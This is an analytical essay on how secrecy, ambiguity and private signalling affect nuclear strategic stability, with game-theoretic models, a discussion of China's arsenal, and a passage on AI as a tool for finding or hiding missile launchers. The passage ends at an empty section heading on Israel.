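# Secrecy and private signalling in nuclear stability, and what carries over to AI programmes

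## What states hide, what they show, and what stability means

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat works only if the rival knows, or at least suspects, that the weapons exist. But a rival who knows too much about them may be able to destroy them before they can be used. So nuclear states reveal some facts about their weapons and hide others. They also refuse to answer certain questions, and they send each other some messages that their own publics never see. Strategists have argued since the 1950s about which of these habits prevent war and which make it more likely. The vocabulary they developed remained in use after the Cold War, and Gavin (2026) notes in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that analysts increasingly apply it to newer technologies, including artificial intelligence.

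### First strike, second strike, stability

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the rival's nuclear forces. A second strike is the retaliation that the victim can still deliver afterwards. Deterrence depends on the second strike, and the size of the arsenal a state displays is a poor guide to it. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the defence think tank RAND, made this point in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), in reply to a journalist who thought that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Even if each bomber had a separate site and a shelter strong enough to stand at the lip of the bomb crater, Wohlstetter put its chance of survival at about one in a million, too low for the threat of retaliation to deter an attack.

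Strategic stability means that no side gains by striking first in a crisis (crisis stability) or by racing to arm in peacetime (arms-race stability). People also use the phrase more loosely, sometimes for peace between nuclear powers in general. A joint US–Soviet statement of June 1990 supports the narrower sense, defining stability as a relationship that removes incentives for a nuclear first strike (Arbatov 2022). *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton 2013) traces both kinds of instability to a state's fear that its forces are vulnerable. Such a state can put its forces on alert or fire them within hours, or it can spend years building more.

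Both halves of stability have failed, at least partly. On 18 October 1969, at the height of a border crisis with the Soviet Union, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao put China's nuclear forces on alert because he believed a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent. No attack came, but such an alert can look like preparation to fire. The arms-race half failed in early 1962, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the previous summer's crisis over Berlin. By Acton's account, this was part of why he sent missiles to Cuba and began a major build-up of long-range forces.

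Arms-race stability is weak again. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. It expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear powers without limits for the first time in decades (Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *Fears of nuclear arms race rise as US-Russia treaty expires*). China, which never joined, has at least 600 warheads and has added about 100 a year since 2023, according to figures cited by Tandon (2026, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*). Cabello (2026, *¿Hacia una nueva era nuclear?*) reported in November that the leaders of all three countries had since met and restated that nuclear war is neither feasible nor desirable.

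### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic explanation of how a nuclear war that nobody wants could start, and then found that it was less simple than it sounded. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two perfectly rational players could fall victim to their expectations of each other. The book version, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), uses the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would rather let him. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, and may shoot first. The householder can see this, which gives him a reason to shoot before the burglar does. The burglar can see that too, so each is ready to fire in self-defence because he fears the other will do the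 same.

Schelling then put numbers on it. Let peace be worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim, and a simultaneous attack 0. If *h* is below 1, both sides prefer peace to even a successful attack. Now suppose that each side has some probability *P* of attacking when it should not, through madness, accident or a preference for war that the other side has failed to spot. A side that waits can expect (1 − *P*) − *Ph*. A side that attacks can expect (1 − *P*)*h*. Waiting is better as long as

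*P* < 1 − *h*.

When *h* is 0.5 and the risk of irrational attack is 20 per cent, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, so neither side attacks. If the risk rises to 60 per cent, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2, and since both sides can calculate this, both attack.

There is no spiral, because second-guessing the other side adds nothing to the danger below the threshold, and above it war is certain regardless. Oddly, this implies that if a country's ability to attack by surprise is what pushes its enemy over the threshold, it should visibly reduce that ability, or even pay for the enemy's alarm system.

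But the result assumes that both values of *P* are "plainly visible to the two players". This matters for secrecy because, without that assumption, each side has to guess the other's *P*, then guess what the other guesses about its own, and so on without end. Schelling assumed the basic risks were public because he could not otherwise start the calculation.

He did find the spiral in a second model, in which warning systems make mistakes. A radar crew can mistake a bomber for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for a bomber and start a war. For a given budget, reducing one kind of mistake increases the other. A government that grows more afraid of attack will usually tell its crews to respond on less proof. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so its rival has more to fear and tends to do the same. In this model, two rational governments can frighten each other into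 a more dangerous position than either would choose. Both would gain from agreeing to wait for more proof before responding, but neither could check that the other was keeping the agreement. Inspectors can examine a radar, but they can't see how long a commander will wait to be sure, because that depends on instructions and nerve and only shows in a real alarm.

In Gavin's view, this explains little of the historical record. The early strategists took their lessons from Pearl Harbor and July 1914. But by late 1941 both Washington and Tokyo understood that American demands had made war very likely, and most historians now attribute the First World War to political choices more than to mobilisation timetables. Kurtulus (2007), in *The Notion of a “Pre-emptive War”*, disputes the label even for the June 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, which writers routinely call pre-emptive.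 Acton had answered an earlier form of Gavin's objection by pointing out that advocates of stability never blamed war on fear of surprise alone. They claim that once politics has produced a crisis, it is much better if nobody feels pressed to shoot first. That claim survives Gavin's history, but the record is thin. Fear of a nuclear attack has led states to put their forces on alert and to build more of them, but it has not yet led any state to fire.

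### Five things a state can hide

A state can hide that a weapon exists, how many it has, where they are, how they work, or what it intends to do with them. Hiding one of these can have the opposite effect from hiding another, so the word "secrecy" is too broad on its own.

The most basic thing a state can hide is whether it has nuclear weapons at all. Israel has never confirmed that it does, and American governments have long kept quiet about what they knew, for fear that exposure would push other states to arm, as the political scientist Austin Carson explains in E-International Relations' *Austin Carson* (2019). Deterrence by doubt means that an attacker holds back merely because he suspects the target is armed. There can also be doubt about whether a missile in plain view is nuclear. Russia has moved Iskander missiles, which can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, into its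 Baltic territory of Kaliningrad, and Mahnken and Evans (2019) point out in *Ambiguity, Risk, and Limited Great Power Conflict* that outsiders cannot tell which type of warhead is there.

The best-known scare of the early missile age was over how many missiles the Soviet Union had. In September 1961 the Central Intelligence Agency admitted in a memorandum, since published by the State Department, that American estimates of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers ranged from "a few" to 125, and that its own figure of 50 to 100 was probably too high. New information soon brought the official estimate down to between 10 and 25, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). By then the United States had speeded up its own bomber and missile programmes.

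Accurate weapons make it important to hide a force's location. Schelling argued that once an enemy can hit whatever he can find, concrete is no longer enough protection, and a retaliatory force has to rely on moving and hiding. A state with missile submarines, for example, can publish how many it has and lose nothing, provided that nobody knows where they are.

Being wrong about how a weapon works can invalidate a calculation that is otherwise right. In 1956 the physicist P. M. S. Blackett, a Nobel laureate with wartime experience of military research, published a reassuring account of the nuclear balance. He mentioned a report that the Americans had found a way to make hydrogen bombs small enough for an intercontinental missile, but thought it unlikely. The report was true, and Wohlstetter judged that it invalidated Blackett's calculations and much of his optimism. Revealing that secret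 did not make the missiles less effective. Other capabilities, called clandestine, lose much or all of their effect once a rival learns how they work.

Intentions are the hardest to inspect, and the case for hiding them is the most mixed. Schelling thought that a state with no plan for a surprise attack should badly want its enemy to know this, as one of the "secrets we prefer not to keep". Yet he also wanted to use risk to gain bargaining power. In a 1961 memorandum on Berlin that reached President Kennedy, he recommended that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to send a message, with the destruction of targets incidental. Gavin is right that these two pieces of advice conflict, because this kind of coercion depends on keeping a rival unsure of what a state might do, which undermines the certainty that reassurance requires.

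### Secrecy, ambiguity and deception

A state can also hide the same thing in different ways. Secrecy means withholding information, and the rival may not know that there is anything to ask about. Strategic ambiguity means deliberately leaving rivals unsure, by neither confirming nor disproving a capability or an intention. The rival then knows what to ask but cannot get an answer. Deception means giving the rival false information. A state with a weapons plant could tell nobody about it (secrecy), let rumours spread and decline to comment (ambiguity), or show journalists a sham fertiliser factory (deception).

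States can benefit from being ambiguous about their nuclear programmes. Mahnken and Evans observe that North Korea and Iran both won concessions from governments that wanted a clearer view of their programmes. As an example of deception, they cite the Soviet Union's 1982 pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. American officials thought the pledge insincere, and Soviet war plans that came to light later confirmed this, since they provided for early, large-scale use of nuclear weapons.

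Opacity is a lasting condition in which rivals cannot tell whether a capability exists, how large it is, where it is or how it works. Any of the three practices can produce it, and so can technical difficulty, even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

### On stage and off stage

Rivals often know what a state is concealing, although the discussion so far has assumed that they don't. The sociologist Erving Goffman compared everyday life to theatre, with a front stage where people perform for an audience and a backstage where they can stop performing. Carson (2018), in *Secret Wars*, applies this image to limited war, in which the great powers try to keep the fighting within bounds. The front stage is what everyone can see, while the backstage is what governments conceal, and the adversary is there too, as a fellow actor. The audience is mainly the public at home, especially hawks who would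 demand a stronger response if they knew. According to a review in War on the Rocks (2019), the book finds that most such concealment fails against the other belligerents, who know who is involved, and works mostly on the public.

The standard case is the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly deployed by Moscow fought Western aircraft. Carson's earlier article, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), uses this covert air war to show why a government that knows about its opponent's secret activity may decline to expose it. Publicity would have made it harder for either side to keep the war within its existing limits. Each government also learned from the other's silence that it too wanted the war to stay small.

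Off-stage signalling means sending messages, in words or in acts, that the rival is supposed to notice and the public is not. Four terms from the study of bargaining help in judging whether the rival should believe them. Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. Because each side has reasons to exaggerate or conceal what it knows, private information can lead both into a war that a franker exchange would have prevented. A costly signal is a message that the rival believes because a bluffer would be unwilling to send it. Cheap talk is a message that a liar can send as easily as an honest speaker, such as the Soviet pledge of 1982. An audience cost is the political damage that a leader suffers at home for publicly backing down. It can make a public threat more believable, but also harder to back down from.

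A hidden submarine can survive an attack, and a private warning lets the other leader give way without humiliation. But hidden missile numbers left American analysts with estimates ranging from a handful to more than a hundred, and a hidden readiness to fire on a false alarm endangers both sides. The effect of secrecy therefore depends on which of the five things a state hides, and whether it hides them from its rival, the public, or both.

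## Hiding forces so that they survive a first strike

Strategists disagree about most kinds of nuclear secrecy, but few object to a state hiding where its weapons are. An attacker who cannot find every weapon has to expect retaliation. The state that hid them can wait out a doubtful warning, because it could still retaliate after an attack. Hiding a missile does not make it better at destroying the rival's missiles, so one side becomes safer without putting the other in much more danger.

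### The odds of finding everything

Suppose a state has 20 mobile launchers and an attacker destroys every one he finds. If he finds each with probability *p*, independently of the others, his chance of destroying all 20 is *p*²⁰.

| Chance of finding each launcher | Average number missed out of 20 | Chance of finding all 20 | Chance of finding all 40, if there are 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% | 1% |
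| 0.95 | 1 | 36% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% | 67% |

Even an attacker with very good intelligence, who has a 90 per cent chance of finding each of 20 launchers, faces retaliation about seven times out of eight. To be 95 per cent sure of getting all 20, he could miss only about one launcher in 390. A real attack would be harder still, because weapons fail or miss. If he has a 95 per cent chance of finding each launcher and a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one he finds, his chance of destroying all 20 is 13 per cent, compared with 36 per cent if his weapons always worked.

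Whether such odds deter the attacker depends on what he could gain and lose. Let *s* be the chance that the attack disarms the victim completely, *G* the gain if it does, and *L* the loss from retaliation if it doesn't. On average the attacker comes out ahead only if *sG* > (1 − *s*)*L*. Even at 82 per cent, the loss has to be less than about four and a half times the gain, and when the loss is several cities it is hard to think of a gain large enough. McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, similarly wrote in a 1983 essay, quoted by Wu (2013) in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, that safety would take "a kill rate very near 100 per cent".

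### One discovery, twenty launchers

These odds assume that the attacker has to find the launchers one at a time. But all 20 belong to the same army and probably use the same radios and camouflage netting, so whatever reveals one may reveal the rest.

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the attacker has broken the code in which the launchers report their positions. If he has, he finds all of them. If he hasn't, he finds each with probability 0.5. Each launcher's chance of discovery is still 0.90 (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), and on average two still escape, but the attacker's chance of finding all 20 rises from 12 per cent to 80. Only the attacker knows whether he has broken the code, so he can wait to strike until he has. A new sensor that could detect launchers through the netting would have the same effect. The defender's best hope is that the attacker distrusts his source, since a state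 that suspects a leak can use it to send false positions.

Wu describes several shared weaknesses of this kind in the Chinese missile force of the early 2010s. Mobile missiles spent peacetime in garrisons or tunnels, where an attacker could trap them by bombing the entrances. Crews could launch only from sites surveyed in advance, so an enemy who destroyed every site would leave the missiles intact but useless. A state that keeps only one submarine at sea has the same problem, because an enemy who finds that submarine has found the whole force at sea. The US Navy did learn to track Soviet submarines.

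### How much doubt is enough?

Doubt about how many weapons there are can also help protect a small arsenal. An attacker who has found 20 launchers can't be sure that there isn't a twenty-first. If he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that he has missed some, he can't put his chance of destroying them all above 90 per cent, however well he tracks the ones he knows about.

Wu calls the probability that an attacker will suffer nuclear retaliation "first-strike uncertainty", a term the political scientist Devin Hagerty introduced in writing about India and Pakistan. Assured retaliation is a stricter standard, which requires that some weapons survive and remain usable even after a surprise attack in the worst conditions. China fell well short of it for decades. According to Fravel and Medeiros's *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), China had perhaps 75 warheads in 1974, ten years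 after its first nuclear test, and as late as 1992 it had only four missiles that could reach Washington. Most of its shorter-range missiles were kept in caves, and crews had to roll them out, stand them up and fuel them before firing. When the missile force began to develop principles for its own survival in the 1980s, it relied on decoys and on ambiguity about its bases and size.

China's rivals came to believe in its ability to retaliate before its own leaders did. In August 1971 Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, told colleagues that the United States had some ability to disarm China. By 1974 American intelligence credited China with a "modest but credible" ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union. Wu attributes the change to the deployment of about 25 DF-3 missiles, which took four hours to prepare but could be moved and hidden. Chinese leaders had less faith in the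 missiles because few of their regiments could launch one without outside technicians, and they became confident only in the mid-1980s. Foreign analysts could see that missiles were deployed but not whether the crews could fire them, so they assumed they could. Wu thinks this ten-year gap helped keep the peace, because rivals overestimated China's ability to retaliate while China, knowing its own weakness, stayed cautious.

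The evidence shows that 25 slow missiles could change an intelligence estimate, but it is weaker on whether they would have stopped an attack. By 1974 Washington was seeking Beijing as a partner against Moscow and had little reason to attack it. Wu had no internal Soviet estimates and relied on a later article by a Russian colonel. Wu's later *Living with Uncertainty* modelled nuclear exchanges to test China's forces against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found Chinese retaliation "far from assured" each time. The absence of an attack is consistent with the view that doubt is enough to deter, but it is equally consistent with nobody having wanted to attack.

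China has never disclosed how many warheads it has. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate about 620 in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*. They could match the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new silos, and they think many of these are for missiles not yet in service. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) also estimates 620 for January 2026, of which perhaps 34 were deployed. It gives 600 for a year earlier, so growth seems to have slowed sharply from the recent rate of about 100 a year. The Pentagon still expects more than 1,000 by 2030. To reach that number, China would have to build several times faster than it did in 2025, as El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) points out.

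American forecasts of China's arsenal have a poor record. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought that China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 2020 the Pentagon's estimate was in the low 200s. A state that relies on doubt about its arsenal may welcome being overestimated, because it makes a rival less likely to attack. But the rival may also build more weapons in response. According to the Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), uncertainty about China's build-up has led some American officials to assume that China has abandoned its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first and wants parity with the United States. The centre considers both possible, but not necessarily most likely.

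### Whether better sensors are ending concealment

When an attacker is already likely to find each launcher, small improvements in the search make a large difference. Raising the chance of finding each one from 0.95 to 0.99 more than doubles the chance of finding all 20. This makes the argument in *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) worrying. The paper argues that technology is eroding states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals from counterforce, which means attacks on nuclear weapons rather than cities. In a talk of the same name, Lieber attributed the change to more accurate weapons, which undercut hardened shelters, and to a revolution in remote sensing, which undercuts concealment. Lieber and Press concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

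The standard example of mobile missiles being hard to destroy is the hunt for Iraq's Scuds in 1991. The American-led coalition made 1,460 strikes against them, but no evidence showed that it had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Wu cites the case but warns against relying on it, because American intelligence puts far more effort into watching China's nuclear forces in peacetime than it ever put into Iraq's missiles. Chinese crews get warnings when a satellite is due overhead and stop to camouflage their vehicles, but this routine depends on gaps between satellites, which get shorter as the number of satellites grows.

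Keeping track of a launcher is also harder than finding it. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and in that time a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can move up to 20 kilometres from where the attacker last saw it. The attacker therefore needs continuous surveillance, or weapons much closer to the target, for every launcher at once.

Lieber and Press have met the most direct resistance over submarines. Snyder and Pelopidas replied in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines vulnerable. If that is right, better sensors threaten some countries much more than others. A state with quiet submarines can stay hidden while one that depends on truck-mounted missiles becomes easier to find, and US naval intelligence judged in 2009 that China's missile submarines were noisy.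 This is bad for crisis stability, because the state with the most reason to fear a first strike would face a rival with little to fear.

Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, expected that threats to China's ability to retaliate would create pressure to build more weapons or to launch on warning, which means firing before incoming warheads land. There are now signs of both. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, and the Pentagon thinks it has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. The fields are visible in satellite pictures, but outsiders struggle to tell how many of the silos contain missiles. China is also developing an early-warning system whose satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of its launch (The New Indian Express, *First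 N-strike was the fear. Misreading is the new one*, 2026).

Launch on warning would give up one of the main benefits of hiding, which is time to decide. Under the older posture, Chinese leaders could wait until they had confirmed a nuclear attack, and use the time to find out who had made it and how large it was. The Carnegie Endowment's *Modernizing Without Destabilizing* (2020) warns that launch on warning would leave them very little time. They would then be more likely to act on a false alarm, as in Schelling's example of the radar crew and the seagull.

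It isn't clear how much of this build-up comes from fear of American sensors. Chinese strategists have voiced that fear. Fravel and Medeiros describe a scenario in which the United States locates China's nuclear forces, destroys most of them with conventional weapons and then shoots down the few missiles that China launches. But in 2010 they saw little evidence that China planned to go beyond 500 warheads, which it has since done. According to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, the analyst Tong Zhao attributes the expansion largely to a belief that perceived Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness. If he is right, better hiding places alone would not have prevented the expansion.

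### AI as seeker and as hider

Artificial intelligence could help an attacker use the sensors he already has. Satellites produce far more pictures than analysts can study, and avoiding false alarms is often the hard part. Suppose 20 launchers share the roads with 50,000 other heavy lorries. A program that detects 99 per cent of launchers, and mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher, will report about 20 real launchers and 50 false ones. The attacker would have to strike 70 places, or check them all while the launchers kept moving. If AI could cut the false alarm rate to one in ten thousand, by comparing pictures with radio intercepts and each vehicle's past movements, he would have only about 25 places to strike or check.

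The hider can use AI too. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI could add to the fog of war, because a state can use it to plan deception and feed misleading evidence to the enemy's sensors. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, were sceptical that AI would make a disarming strike possible, because hiders would respond with countermeasures and an attacker would need near certainty before taking the risk. Both arguments predate the AI systems of late 2026, but neither depends mainly on AI being weak. Geist's gets stronger as AI improves, provided that both sides have it.

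That proviso matters because a large lead on one side could favour the seeker for some years. An attacker who runs all his pictures through one trained model also risks shared failure, because the model may detect launchers under a given type of camouflage everywhere or nowhere. As with a broken code, he has a chance of finding everything at once, but unlike a codebreaker he may not know whether he has succeeded. The results don't show which launchers the model missed, and a good decoy looks like a real launcher. He can test the model against his own launchers and camouflage, but that helps only if the enemy's are similar.

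There is little public evidence of how nuclear states use AI. Kristensen and Korda report that AI now contributes to many of the systems states use to command and monitor their nuclear forces. Its main role is assumed to be support work such as maintenance and training, while people make targeting and launch decisions. These programmes are closely guarded, though, and the assumption does not cover how far intelligence agencies use AI to look for other countries' missiles.

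For now the hider seems to have the easier task, because only a few of his launchers need to survive, while the attacker must destroy them all. But this depends on the hider having enough launchers, and on those launchers having no shared weakness that AI could find.

### What hiding costs

A weapon that an enemy cannot find is also harder for its own government to control. A crew in a forest needs a way to receive orders, and it may give away its position if it replies by radio. The government can let the crew hold a warhead and risk an unauthorised launch, or keep the warhead elsewhere and risk losing the chance to use it. China has mostly chosen control, and is thought to store nearly all its warheads apart from their missiles, so its forces need warning of an attack to get ready. Wu takes this as proof that Chinese leaders put political control ahead of survival. Kristensen and colleagues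 add that Xi Jinping's purge of senior officers, including leaders of the missile force, makes him seem unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal times. A submarine has to carry its warheads on patrol, so they can't be stored separately. Some American officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that Chinese submarines now patrol with warheads aboard, but nobody has confirmed it.

A state that hides its missiles only when a crisis comes risks alarming its rival, as China did with its alert in 1969. It can avoid this risk by keeping some of its force dispersed all the time, but then the problem of control becomes permanent.

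Secrecy can also damage a government's own thinking. Fravel and Medeiros found that for decades many officers in China's missile force could not tell even their families what they specialised in, and that the secrecy stifled debate within the army and between ministries. China began serious research on nuclear strategy only in the 1980s, some twenty years after its first test. The Cultural Revolution was partly responsible for the delay, but Zhao reports that many top Chinese officials and experts still know little about the strategy.

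The most dangerous consequence of concealment may come from hiding nuclear missiles among conventional ones. China's DF-26 missile has a range of several thousand kilometres and can carry either kind of warhead. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would have strong reasons to attack conventional DF-26s, and it might destroy nuclear ones by mistake. Chinese leaders could then conclude that the United States had begun to disarm them. James Acton calls such mixing entanglement, and he has extended the argument to the satellites and radars that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attacker might disable them to win a conventional battle, and the victim might mistake this for preparation for a nuclear strike.

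An opponent could also mistake a conventional launch for a nuclear one. In one scenario from the UK government's *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations*, China fires a conventional missile, its opponent makes this mistake and launches on warning, and China retaliates. In another, China puts conventional missiles next to nuclear ones so that an enemy will be afraid to attack either. Fravel and Medeiros found Chinese military writings suggesting that a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces could bring a nuclear response, which makes that fear more reasonable.

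Ambiguity about whether missiles carry nuclear or conventional warheads can protect them in peacetime but make a war over them more dangerous. It is hard to judge from experience how much more dangerous. Russia has fired its nuclear-capable Oreshnik missile at Ukraine with conventional warheads, and nobody responded with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so this is little evidence of what would happen if a nuclear state had to guess whether an incoming missile was nuclear.

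## Leaving rivals unsure whether the weapon exists

The launchers and submarines discussed so far belong to states known to have nuclear weapons. Other states have left their rivals unsure whether they have any. An attacker's worry about a bomb may protect a state that has not built one, but this protection has a limit. If it worked so well that no state bothered to build the bomb, rivals would realise this and the doubt would disappear.

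### A small power with a secret

In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2008) modelled a small power that chooses whether to arm and then whether to let anyone check whether it has. In a 1992 model, Joel Sobel had treated each country's strength as given and found that weak countries gain from ambiguity because attackers cannot tell them from strong ones.

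The newer model has two players. A is a big power that everyone knows is armed. B is a small power that starts without advanced weapons and can pay to develop them, though the attempt may fail. Only A knows how much it would gain from attacking B, a number *a* that can be negative, and only B knows whether it is "normal" or "crazy". A crazy B is still rational, but it values the weapons more than a normal B does and is more likely to do something with them that hurts A, such as sharing them with terrorists.

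Once A knows its gain and B knows its type, A sends B a cheap-talk message. B decides whether to invest in weapons, and if it does, it privately learns whether the investment succeeded. B then admits or refuses inspectors, who can tell without error whether B is armed but not whether it is crazy. Finally, A decides whether to attack.

Attacking an armed B reduces A's payoff by an extra amount *c*. Leaving an armed B alone also harms A, slightly if B is normal and severely if B is crazy, and an attack would remove that harm. A is one of three types, depending on its gain from attacking. A dove would lose by attacking even an unarmed B. A hawk expects to gain by attacking even a B it knows is armed. An opportunist falls between them and would attack if it knew B was unarmed, but not if it knew B was armed. Inspections are useful only to opportunists, because hawks and doves would act the same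 way whatever the inspectors found.

### Why inspections can cause arming

Suppose A always learns whether B is armed, which the paper calls full disclosure. An armed B then has to fear only hawks, while an unarmed B has to fear opportunists as well. Unless weapons are very expensive, both types of B invest in them. A would like to promise not to attack an unarmed B, since B would then have less need of weapons. But B knows that an opportunist would break this promise after learning that B was unarmed. If A gives up inspections instead, it cannot tell whether B is unarmed and so cannot take advantage of that weakness.

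Under full ambiguity, B never admits inspectors. A cannot see B's weapons, so having them does not reduce the chance of an attack, and they are useful to B only if A attacks anyway. A also attacks slightly less often than it would attack a visibly unarmed state, because the opportunists with the least to gain fear that B might be armed. Both effects make weapons less attractive, so the normal type may invest only some of the time, though the crazy type always does.

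In the model, if B never armed, A would have nothing to fear and would attack more, which would give B a reason to arm. B therefore ends up arming just often enough to keep A unsure. Baliga and Sjöström point out that B's costs may be private, in which case B can do this without randomising, by arming when weapons cost it little, because A cannot tell whether they do.

### Why an armed state may not show its weapons

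An armed B would seem to have a reason to invite the inspectors in, since opportunists would leave it alone once they had seen the weapons. If every armed state did this, refusing inspection would show that a state was unarmed, and states could no longer keep their rivals unsure.

In the model, a normal B keeps its weapons hidden because it expects that displaying them would make A think it is crazy. When armed states normally stay silent, A has to interpret any display. Only a crazy B enjoys having weapons in peacetime, so it has more to gain from avoiding a war and more reason to try a display. A therefore takes a display as a sign that B is crazy, and A most wants to attack a crazy state that has weapons.

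This works only if a crazy state's weapons would do A more harm than fighting an armed B would. Otherwise, showing weapons always makes an attack less likely, so every armed state shows them. Baliga and Sjöström found a real example of the fear of showing weapons in North Korea, whose vice foreign minister told visiting American scientists that a report confirming the country's weapons might lead the United States to act against it.

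### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, but the formulas come from the paper. Let A's gain *a* be equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. A loses an extra 0.6 if it fights an armed B. If A leaves an armed B alone, it loses 0.1 if B is normal and 1.0 if B is crazy, and the chance that B is crazy is 0.1. B's investment succeeds half the time. B's loss from an attack is 1.05 times the benefit it gets from being armed when the attack comes, so weapons cancel most of the damage.

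With these numbers, A is a dove half the time. The average harm from an armed B is 0.19 (0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.1), so A is a hawk if its gain exceeds 0.6 − 0.19 = 0.41, which happens 29.5 per cent of the time. A is an opportunist the remaining 20.5 per cent of the time.

Under full disclosure, both types of B invest, and half of them succeed. A attacks an armed B with probability 0.295 and an unarmed B with probability 0.5, so the average probability of attack is about 0.40.

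Under full ambiguity the result depends on the normalised cost of investing, κ. This is the cost divided by the chance of success and by the benefit of being armed in a war. Hidden weapons benefit B only if A attacks, so the normal type is undecided about investing exactly when

chance of attack = κ.

Let κ be 0.48. A then has to attack 48 per cent of the time, which means whenever its gain is above 0.04. For an A with a gain of exactly 0.04 to be undecided as well, the gain must equal the expected cost of running into weapons. If *x* is the chance that the normal type invests, this requires

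0.04 = 0.5 × [0.1 × (0.6 − 1.0) + 0.9*x* × (0.6 − 0.1)].

The first term in the bracket is negative because attacking a crazy armed state prevents more harm to A than the fight causes. Solving gives *x* = 0.27. If κ is 0.43 instead, *x* = 0.71.

| | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity, κ = 0.48 | Full ambiguity, κ = 0.43 | Mixed inspections, κ = 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal type invests | 1 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
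| B ends up armed | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| A attacks | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| A attacks and B is armed | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

When κ is 0.48, ambiguity cuts the chance that B is armed from 50 per cent to 17 per cent, and every type of A prefers it to disclosure. Even the undecided type, whose gain is 0.04 and which has the most reason to want inspections, expects a loss of 0.062 under ambiguity and 0.075 under disclosure. But the chance of an attack rises from 40 per cent to 48 per cent. Opportunists who would have left a visibly armed B alone now attack without knowing whether B is armed, and some end up fighting an armed state by mistake. War with an armed B still becomes less common overall, because fewer Bs are armed.

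Doubt about whether B is armed deters very few attacks. A attacks 48 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if it knew that B was unarmed. B's normal type does slightly better than it would under disclosure, but only because it saves so much on weapons. If an armed B disclosed its weapon and A took it for the crazy type, the chance of an attack would rise to 70 per cent.

When a weapon costs 0.43, the normal type usually invests anyway. Ambiguity therefore prevents less arming than it does at higher costs, and some opportunists would rather know whether the weapon exists. For example, an A with a gain of 0.14 expects to lose 0.082 under ambiguity but only 0.025 under disclosure.

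Every type of A prefers ambiguity only when κ lies between about 0.47 and 0.49. Above 0.49, the normal type would stay unarmed even if it could hide nothing, so the usual argument for inspections holds. Below about 0.40, the normal type is certain to arm even under full ambiguity. Other parameter values would widen or narrow the range, but Benson and Wen (2012) reached a similar conclusion in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, using a model in which the big power can also pay the small one to disarm. They found that ambiguity is best for both sides only under limited conditions, and that inspections more often bring peace.

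### When the big power demands inspections

In the model's mixed-inspections equilibrium, an opportunist wants information, so it opens with a tough message that amounts to a demand for inspections. B then always invests, and admits the inspectors only if the investment succeeds. If B refuses, A concludes that B is unarmed and attacks. Doves and hawks open with a conciliatory message, since neither needs information and both would prefer B to stay unarmed. B then invests less often and never reveals whether it is armed.

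In the example, with κ at 0.43, A sends the tough message in this equilibrium when its gain is between about 0.03 and 0.22, which happens roughly one time in ten. After a conciliatory message, the normal type invests with probability 0.65. Every type of A does at least as well as it would under full disclosure.

The arrangement is vulnerable because hawks say the same things as doves. If hawks are too common, B will not believe any conciliatory message, and the arrangement breaks down. In the example, hawks can make up at most a fraction κ of all hawks and doves, and they make up 0.37. Baliga and Sjöström expect this to matter less with nuclear weapons, because few leaders would attack a state they knew had them.

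The model implies that some real states that have the weapon will keep quiet about it for fear of how they would look, and that a state that cannot hide its weakness will be more eager to arm. It also implies that leaving rivals unsure will fail fairly often.

### Israel

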